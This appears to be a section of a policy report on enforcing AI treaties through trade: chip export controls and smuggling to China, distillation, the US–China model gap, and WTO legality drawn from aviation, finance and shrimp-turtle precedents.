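The Basel Convention on hazardous waste forbids members to trade such waste with non-parties unless they make a separate agreement with standards at least as sound as the convention's. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, uses such agreements to keep trading, so it loses little by staying outside. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, allows trade with a non-party whose authorities issue documents comparable to CITES permits. Both approaches keep trade under some supervision, but they remove much of the pressure to join.

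Negotiators still consider the stricter approach of the Montreal Protocol. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* recommends that drafters of a plastics treaty consider banning all imports from non-parties of the plastics the treaty covers.

### Ratings for airlines, ships and banks

Trager and colleagues' certification scheme follows different precedents, in which a country's access to markets depends more on how well it supervises an industry than on which treaties it has signed.

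The US aviation regulator has rated other countries' supervision of their airlines since 1992, against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It lowered Mexico's rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the US regulator restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its laws and strengthened its own regulator. The penalty was mild enough to impose on a close trading partner, and Mexico knew which deficiencies it had to correct.

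Countries also copy one another's decisions. Trager and colleagues describe Britain's decision to stop flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner crashed in 2015, and note that other governments may consider such a decision when making their own. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. An AI certification scheme could spread in the same way if one large market began using the ratings.

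Port officials enforce international shipping rules. The International Maritime Organization audits governments but cannot punish them. A port can inspect, delay or detain a ship from a country that falls short, and even a ship from a compliant country may face costly checks if it has recently visited a port with poor security. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires members to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own, so a shipowner gains little by registering in a country outside the treaty. The equivalent for AI would be to test every product to the same standard wherever it came from, which is closer to the EU AI Act than to a ban on imports from uncertified countries.

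The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and assesses more than 200 countries and territories, most of which are not members. It checks whether each has the necessary laws and whether authorities apply them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst cases go on a "black list". Banks often respond by avoiding customers in listed countries or checking them more closely, so a listing can harm a country before any government imposes a restriction. North Korea and Iran have spent many years on the black list without complying.

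### Two figures on compliance and safety

Trager and colleagues cite two trends as signs that the FATF and ICAO systems work. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, and aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019.

The FATF figure partly reflects a change in measurement. Before 2013, its assessors gave a single rating that combined a country's laws with how well they worked. They now score the two separately, and the 76% refers only to laws and institutions. A country with good laws and poor enforcement could therefore score better under the new method without changing anything. The FATF's 2022 review found that practical results lagged well behind the laws. Some of the increase is surely real, since governments passed many new laws to avoid or leave the lists, but the figures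 do not show that money laundering fell.

The aviation figure understates how much safer flying became. Airlines carried roughly 9 million passengers in 1945 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Dividing the accident counts by those totals gives about one accident per 220,000 passengers in 1945 and one per 196 million in 2019, so the rate fell by a factor of nearly 900.

Market access can explain only a small part of that improvement. Jet engines, radar, better weather forecasts and better pilot training all reduced accidents, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. The US ratings began in 1992 and ICAO's compulsory audits in 1999, by which time most of the improvement had already happened. Common standards may have contributed from the beginning, but the figure is weak evidence about the value of excluding countries that fail to meet them. A better test would compare accident rates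 in countries that lost their US rating with those in similar countries that kept it.

### What a broad study of treaties found

In a 2022 study that Scholefield and colleagues cite, Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked for measurable effects across many treaties. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and checked 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. The team then combined results from the 82 higher-quality studies.

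*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises findings that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results; complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not.

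Trager and colleagues cite the study as showing that treaties with "a trade component" are much more likely to work, but the result covers only treaties about trade or finance, not safety treaties with a trade ban added. The finding on enforcement also supports trade clauses less than it might seem to, because Poirier and Hoffman's examples of enforcement are financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. A country can be expelled only from a body it belongs to, so this evidence is mostly about making members comply and has little bearing on getting outsiders to join.

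The combined figures do not directly measure how much a treaty changed. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and a small effect in a large sample can have a high Z-statistic. Strong enforcement may also look more effective than it was if countries accept it mainly when they already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman call for better research on when particular mechanisms work.

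An average can also hide exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol. Governments negotiated it through a UN agency, although the study found no measurable effect for treaties negotiated that way. The study also found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects. If that holds for AI, a small founding group that later admits others would be more likely to produce an effective treaty than a conference of every country.

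### Which conditions hold for AI?

Substitutes are probably the main reason the Montreal Protocol turned out differently from the nuclear case. A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, and chemical companies could profit from selling the replacements. A government that wanted a nuclear bomb had no comparable alternative, and several kept pursuing one despite expensive restrictions.

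Whether AI would have a substitute depends on the treaty. Under the certification scheme, a supervised model could do nearly everything an unsupervised one could, and chip and model makers could keep selling their products. MIRI's draft would leave existing AI in use, which may satisfy a country that wants translation software or help for its doctors. But the draft would offer no substitute to a government that hoped for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, or to companies whose business depends on building stronger models.

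The supply of AI hardware is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A buyer in Khan's position would find it much harder to assemble a lithography machine from unlisted parts. This concentration would help less if China stayed outside, because China has its own chip industry and could supply others. AI models have many more producers than chips do, and open-weight developers give their models away.

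AI chips are also fairly easy to detect. Scher and colleagues base their verification plan on the chips being expensive and specialised, and on frontier development needing thousands of them. Officials can count chips at the factory and look for them in data centres, much as they could record tonnes of CFCs. The comparison weakens under a very low training ceiling, which a country could reach with a few dozen chips.

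Unlike CFCs, AI models can be copied. A smuggler who sells a tonne of CFCs needs another tonne to make a second sale, and someone has to manufacture it. But a single leaked copy of a model's parameters could supply every non-party, and the owner might not notice the leak.

The Montreal Protocol also had time to grow. It took ten years to reach 163 countries and more than twenty to become universal, but it still worked because ozone damage builds up gradually and a late member's cuts still help. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–Chinese halt on AI would have only a couple of years. It would therefore need to deny chips to capable outsiders from its first day, before its membership had grown enough to put much pressure on them to join.

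## How well does denying chips work in practice?

The best available test of export denial is the US-led effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in October 2022. It has left China with far less computing power than the United States. But smugglers, foreign data centres and Chinese factories have made up some of the shortfall, and Chinese developers still release models only months behind American ones. Because the controls never offered China access in return for safer behaviour, they are evidence of how well denial can contain a country but not of whether it can persuade one to join a treaty.

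### The rules since 2022

The United States at first restricted sales to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. Since 2022 it has restricted whole classes of chips and equipment. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can control what TSMC makes in Taiwan.

| Date | Change in US policy | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
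| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to more chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the stronger H200 replaces a presumption of denial | Looser |
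| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in foreign data centres that serve large Chinese customers | Tighter |

The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the 2023 limits, is the clearest example of what happens when a rule changes. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Together those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly 45,000 a quarter.

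The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The black market may therefore have replaced much of the lost supply, although smugglers were already active before April, so not all of this trade was new. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, so American policy does not explain all of China's later shortage.

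### Smuggling

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a model of two possible routes, in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers, or cloud companies acting as fronts place large orders and send part of them on to China. At the central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

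Epoch AI later estimated that a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents had leaked to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch's researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first used evidence from the export side. They added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted weak allegations, and assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, which gave 530,000. The second used sales in China. They multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000.

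The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses. The share that investigators find could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and the central figure draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China in the indictment. In the other, journalists reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres.

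Trade records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy very roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, since countries often differ in how they record goods that pass through a third port.

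Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first such acknowledgement. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. The testimony makes it hard to dispute that smuggling occurs, but it gives no new estimate of its scale.

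Black-market buyers could also get recent hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their computing power tripled because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

CNAS calculated that three smuggling operations probably earned more than twice what the responsible US agency spent in a year on enforcing export controls. A bigger enforcement budget might therefore achieve a lot. CNAS also recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China.

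### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips in another country instead of buying smuggled ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. One per cent of the rentable ones would be 90,000, more than seven times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

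The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. The Commerce Department's BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule can also apply if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. A treaty could control rentals in the same way, by attaching conditions to the chips.

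The rule measures computing power in units that multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million units equals about 760 H100s. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume, these could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 15 days, but would need more than four years for 10<sup>26</sup>. The US limit would therefore hold back large frontier runs while allowing runs at the treaty's ceiling. Data centres that work together count as a single data centre, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites.

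The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported an early sign of the rule's effect. People familiar with the matter said the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If each new model were still as close to the frontier at release, a one-year gap would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

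That forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cut-off. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the rule's full effect will take longer to appear.

### Chinese chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, manufactures them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with an older type of machine, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits production.

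Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has about 60% of an H100's performance. The company does not plan to release a chip close to the H200, which Nvidia has sold since 2024, until the end of 2027. Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 vary widely but average around 390,000 H200-equivalents. This is less than the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100.

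IFP, a Washington think tank, expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand. It estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Smuggling at its 2025 rate could roughly double China's new supply and halve the US advantage.

Software also makes Chinese chips less attractive. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. CNAS found hardware information for 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and developers had trained only two of them on Chinese chips.

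Controls on chipmaking equipment seem to have held better than controls on chips. A lithography scanner is enormous and needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep it working, while smugglers can relabel a box of servers as tea or toys. Even so, Huawei obtained some chips from the chipmaker TSMC, and US officials investigated how.

One objection to denying China chips is that it gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. IFP replies that China will probably require its companies to buy domestic chips whatever the US does, so American exports would add to China's supply without replacing local production. China's restrictions on the H20 support this view, although they came after three years of US controls and may have been partly a response to them.

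### Copying foreign models

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. In July 2026, US officials and companies were in dispute with Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described allegations that Moonshot had extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. By September, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credited the companies' efficiency, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

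Measures against distillation appear to have slowed at least one developer. The Business Times reported that Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but fell behind, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger.

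Open-weight models weaken chip controls further, because a country outside the treaty can use one without training its own. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The country would still need chips to run the model for many users, but far fewer than to train one.

### How far is China behind?

As of December 2026, most estimates put the best released Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

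Kimi K3 seemed to contradict these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that this pattern fits the distillation allegations. One possible reason is that American companies block many cyber requests, so anyone copying their models would collect few good examples of cyber skills.

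On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had matched an American one within 93 days on one index but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another. Caixin Global (2026) cites a difference of 2.7% between the top models in Stanford's AI Index, which can make the gap look even smaller, but a few points on a test near its maximum score can represent months of work.

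Chip controls do not explain the whole gap. American developers were ahead before the controls began: OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first broad rule. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before the controls. American companies also have much more private investment.

Smuggling and distillation narrow the gap between the leader and countries denied chips, so fully effective controls might produce a larger gap than the current one. But a country that copies the leader may stay only a few months behind however few chips it has, because its progress depends partly on how quickly it can copy.

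Epoch AI's data include models that scored about the same despite being trained with very different amounts of computing power. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and scored 147 on the index. Four months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the scores' margins of error overlap. Still, a country with only a hundredth of the computing power for a training run would not necessarily be years behind.

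### Would denial work better or worse over time?

A country with a fixed stock of chips quickly falls behind. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would be almost 100 times larger after five years. If the world's stock grew as fast as sales, the share held by the country with 20,000 chips in the earlier example would fall from about 0.1% to about 0.001%, and many of its chips would have worn out.

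But the same chips can train better models each year as methods improve. MIRI's researchers assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, over five years. The table shows how many H100s a 100-day training run would need to produce a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. The twofold and fivefold columns illustrate slower and faster progress.

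| Years from now | Twofold fall each year | Threefold fall each year | Fivefold fall each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,700 | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| 1 | 5,850 | 3,900 | 2,340 |
| 2 | 2,930 | 1,300 | 470 |
| 3 | 1,460 | 430 | 94 |
| 4 | 730 | 140 | 19 |
| 5 | 370 | 48 | 4 |

Some recent comparisons suggest a much faster fall. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher in August 2025 than xAI's Grok 3 had six months earlier, and it used about one-seventieth of the training compute. One pair of models cannot establish a yearly rate, since Grok 3 may have used its computing power inefficiently and OpenAI could draw on its own stronger models. But a country that gets access to other developers' methods or outputs could well improve its training efficiency more than threefold a year.

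Denial therefore works better over time if members keep building stronger models and want to stay ahead, because outsiders miss each new generation of chips. It works worse over time if members stop at a fixed ceiling and want nobody to pass it, because the compute needed to reach that ceiling keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, then after a little over two years a country with 1,000 H100s could match today's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model in a 100-day training run. A renter limited to 760 H100s under the new US rule could do so after about two and a half years.

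A country can also fall further behind in capability without its lag in months growing. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would take about seven months to advance eight points, the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. The measured lag was only four months, which suggests that the frontier had sped up. A country four months behind during rapid progress can be further behind in capability than one seven months behind during slow progress.

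### A treaty that includes China

A US–Chinese treaty would remove the largest known market for smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not currently illegal within China, so brokers can advertise them openly. MIRI's draft would require China to track its chips, close this market and control its own exports. Chinese developers, including those that now publish open-weight models, would face the same limits as American ones.

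There would be more remaining outsiders than countries the United States now targets, and chips could be smuggled to each one or through it to another. Most have less demand for chips than China and fewer engineers, but they would not need many chips to exceed a very low ceiling. One smuggler in China reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s, about 20 times the 117 needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Even if smuggling to all outsiders were only 1% of the estimated total for China, it would supply 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough for 56 such runs at once.

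The record therefore gives little reason to think that export denial alone could enforce MIRI's ceiling. Export denial is more promising for a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, because a 100-day run of that size needs about 117,000 chips, which a small country would find hard to smuggle, power and hide.

### A treaty without China

If China stayed out, a treaty would mostly strengthen the existing controls. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could accept a shared duty to refuse sales. Countries on the smuggling routes could also agree to inspect data centres and police re-exports.

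With no treaty in place, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. Qualifying American-owned users are exempt. A treaty could replace this requirement with easier access for countries that join and track their chips. That would give them a commercial reason to stop smuggling, which they mostly lack when smuggling undermines only an American policy.

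The US loosened its chip export controls twice between July 2025 and January 2026. A treaty might also be more stable than US policy, because one government could not reverse the rules on its own during trade talks. But members could find it just as hard to tighten a limit that technical progress had made too loose.

Even a better-enforced embargo would leave China with its own chips, engineers and large models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and a co-author separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets through smuggling, distillation and other American sources. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If those companies stopped entirely, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy, but they could use the time to catch up using their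 own chips. The current gap of a few months cannot show how long that would take, because Chinese developers have kept it while American companies were advancing.

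## Do the clauses break WTO trade rules, and could safety excuse them?

Refusing to sell a country AI chips, or banning its AI products, would probably break basic WTO rules if that country is a WTO member. But the rules have exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A carefully designed ban on commercial AI products might qualify for that exception, but a ban on everything developed with AI almost certainly would not. Governments could also invoke an exception for national security.

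### Older promises still count

Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, if one state is party to two treaties and another is party only to the earlier one, the earlier treaty governs their obligations to each other. So if the country that ordered 20,000 chips belongs to the WTO, an exporting member could not rely on the AI treaty to justify refusing the order. More than 160 countries and territories belong to the WTO, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Iran and North Korea do not, so they would have no claim under WTO rules.

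Even a country that had joined an AI regime might complain to the WTO if it lost its certificate. In a 2015 case about Peru's import duties, the WTO's appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, indicated that members should change their WTO obligations through the organization's procedures rather than through side agreements. The tribunal has had no members since 2020, but its rulings remain the best guide to what the rules mean.

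### Selling chips abroad

The WTO's main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It allows tariffs, but Article XI generally forbids members to ban or limit imports or exports. A presumption of denial would break this rule even if officials occasionally made exceptions. Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires members to extend any trade advantage they give one country to all WTO members, including advantages on exports. MIRI's draft would also break this rule by approving chip sales to parties and refusing them to everyone else.

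China lost two cases over export limits, one on raw materials such as bauxite and zinc in 2012 and one on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum in 2014. It argued that the limits conserved scarce resources and, in the first case, that some of them reduced pollution. The judges rejected these arguments, partly because China had not comparably restricted its own manufacturers, which could keep buying materials that their foreign competitors struggled to get.

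Members of MIRI's treaty would be in a stronger position than China, because they would also limit their own training runs. The Secure Chips Agreement would be harder to defend on this point, because its members could keep building frontier models with the chips they denied to others. They would have to show that they treated outsiders differently because of differences in supervision rather than for commercial gain.

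### Buying AI from abroad

An import ban that applied only at the border would break Article XI. A workable ban would also have to cover domestic sales, and a panel would probably examine such a law under Article III, which requires members to treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products. Whether products are alike depends mainly on how closely they compete, so two identical water pumps are alike even if an engineer designed one of them with an uncertified AI model.

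A health risk can make similar products unlike. In a 2001 case about a French ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body ruled that the cancer risk had to count when comparing asbestos fibres with safer substitutes. A member could similarly argue that a supervised model and an unsupervised one are different products. That argument would not work for the pumps, since neither pump is more dangerous than the other.

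For AI sold online, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) probably matters more. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, rejects a general classification of generative AI as a good and analyses it as a service. GATS has its own most-favoured-nation rule, which a ban on chatbots from uncertified states would break. Whether a member must let in foreign chatbots at all depends on its commitments for each type of service.

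Many of those commitments date from the 1990s, but they can still cover newer technology. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that a US commitment on recreational services included online gambling, although the United States said it had not intended this. It also accepted that banning online gambling could be necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, partly because its law seemed to let American companies take online bets on horse races. A member that banned foreign AI services but let its own companies sell unlicensed ones could lose for the same reason.

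GATS would help a non-party much less if members refused to rent it chips or let it use their models, because the agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers and the non-party would be the customer. So a member could probably block remote access with less legal risk than refusing to export chips, even though both restrictions deny the buyer the same computing power.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires that mandatory product rules not discriminate between like products or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the EU AI Act's prohibitions on certain AI systems could conflict with both the TBT Agreement and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Those prohibitions apply to systems from any country, based on what they do. A ban based on where a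 model was trained would be more vulnerable to a discrimination claim.

### The argument for an exception

Trager and colleagues defend their proposed trade restrictions in a legal appendix. They concede it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI, but assume that it does. They rely on the general exceptions in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV, which permit measures necessary to protect life or health if governments do not use them for unjustifiable discrimination or disguised protectionism. They add that these exceptions arguably cover how a product was made as well as the finished product.

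Whether safety can excuse a trade restriction depends mostly on whether the restriction is "necessary". According to Trager and colleagues, a panel considers how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The panel then asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI restrictions to pass this test if the restrictions reduce risk effectively and follow internationally agreed standards.

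Preventing serious harm from AI is probably an important enough aim to support a safety defence. Governments would not need to wait for scientists to agree about the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that, under the WTO's asbestos ruling, a member may rely in good faith on a minority view that is "qualified and respected".

But the measure must really be about safety. MIRI's researchers want to ban AI services from non-parties mainly to keep members' companies from being undercut, and Article XX has no exception for unfair competition. The export ban in Senator Sanders's bill would have a similar problem, because its conditions go well beyond safety.

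In January 2026, a WTO panel closely examined the United States' motives for giving extra tax credits to clean-electricity projects that used American steel, iron and components. According to Jingyuan Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (2026), the United States admitted that the credits were inconsistent with WTO rules but claimed that they protected public morals against Chinese trade practices. The panel accepted that forced labour and theft were moral concerns. It rejected the defence because the law referred to economic and security aims, and nothing in the way the credits worked expressed moral disapproval.

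The panel also noted that the United States subsidised industries to regain dominance while condemning China for doing much the same. A government that banned uncertified AI while paying its own companies to develop AI faster could face the same criticism. The ban would be easier to defend if the legislation gave safety reasons and imposed the same safety rules at home.

### Would a ban be necessary?

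The case for banning an unsupervised frontier model is fairly strong, because the ban would keep a possible danger out of the country. That reason does not apply to a pump designed with the model. Suppose an engineer pays a developer in an uncertified state $200 to use its model to redesign a pump that then earns $1 million a year in exports. Banning the pump would block $1 million of trade a year to deny the developer $200. If the engineer used a free open-weight model, the developer would lose nothing.

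In a 2007 case about a Brazilian ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body said that a measure as restrictive as an import ban should make a material contribution to its aim. A ban on pumps could contribute only by putting pressure on the foreign government, and that pressure would be weak because officials would miss most violations. A member would probably struggle to justify such a ban as necessary.

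The obvious alternative to an import ban on AI products is to test each product, whatever country it comes from. In the asbestos case, Canada argued that France could have allowed asbestos with safety precautions, but the Appellate Body ruled that France could aim to stop the risk completely, which precautions would not do. A member could likewise reject product tests for frontier models, because testing a finished model cannot yet establish that it is safe.

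This reply is weaker for narrow products. Tests on past X-rays can measure how often the tumour software in the earlier example makes mistakes. If the software cannot do anything else, a hospital may not need to know how well the developer's government supervises AI. A ban limited to large general-purpose models and products that give users access to those models' wider abilities would be easier to justify.

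Whether safety could excuse refusing a chip order also depends on the size of the order. Under a training ceiling as low as MIRI's, members could defend refusing even a small one. But 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so under that ceiling members could hardly claim that they had to refuse those chips to a country with few others.

### Shrimp from uncertified countries

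The closest precedent for the certification scheme is a US ban on some shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers can trap and drown sea turtles, so US law requires nets with turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape. Section 609, a US law passed in 1989, banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles unless they came from a certified country. Countries could qualify by requiring the devices or by showing that their shrimp fishing posed no threat to turtles.

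India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. According to *US Shrimp*, a commentary on the case, the United States did not dispute that the ban broke Article XI, and relied entirely on the general exceptions. In its 1998 ruling, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that the ban was related to conserving an exhaustible natural resource and that American boats faced similar rules.

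The ruling supports Trager and colleagues' claim that an exception can cover how a product was made, since a shrimp caught with the device is identical to one caught without it. However, it is easier to show that a ban is "relating to" the conservation of natural resources than that it is "necessary" to protect life or health. AI is not a natural resource, so an AI ban would have to pass the harder test.

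The American ban then failed because of how officials applied it. The opening words of Article XX forbid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". The table lists the main problems, the changes the United States made and what similar changes would mean for AI.

| Problem in 1998 | US revision | Equivalent for an AI import ban |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries needed essentially the same programme as the United States | Programmes could differ if they were "comparable in effectiveness" | Certify countries that control dangerous training in other ways, or where nobody trains large models |
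| Shrimp caught with the right devices could not enter from uncertified countries | Officials let such shrimp in | Admit AI from companies that have accepted equivalent supervision |
| The United States negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others | It made comparable efforts in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia | Offer all affected countries serious talks before the ban starts |
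| Governments got no hearing or written reasons when officials refused certification | Officials explained their initial assessments and considered new evidence | Explain each refusal and let the government respond |

Malaysia argued that these changes were not enough and that the United States should have concluded an agreement on turtles before banning shrimp imports. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in 2001, because requiring an agreement would have let any country in the talks veto the ban. The United States only had to keep making serious, good-faith efforts to reach one. Malaysia also objected that the revised rules did not mention its particular conditions. The Appellate Body found the rules flexible enough to take those conditions into account if Malaysia applied for certification, which it had never done.

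The founders of an AI regime could therefore begin without the consent of every country they might exclude, but they would first have to offer those countries a real chance to negotiate. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's plan, which would need to deny chips to capable outsiders from the first day.

Members could also discuss their import laws in the WTO's TBT Committee. *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) describes it as a forum where governments review one another's planned AI rules and identify possible problems early. Using it would help members show that they had listened to other countries, but it would not replace treaty negotiations.

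### Careful companies in uncertified states

The second row of the table would require the biggest change to Trager and colleagues' scheme, which certifies countries rather than companies. Suppose the X-ray company trained its model on rented chips in a certified state, under that state's regulator. Excluding the software because the company's own government lacked a certificate would closely resemble excluding shrimp caught with the right device.

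Members would have a better argument if the training took place in the uncertified state. Inspectors can examine a fishing net but may be unable to check what a foreign company did in its own data centre, and a hostile government could order the company to lie. The International AI Organization could offer to inspect such companies directly and exclude only those that refused or whose governments blocked the inspections.

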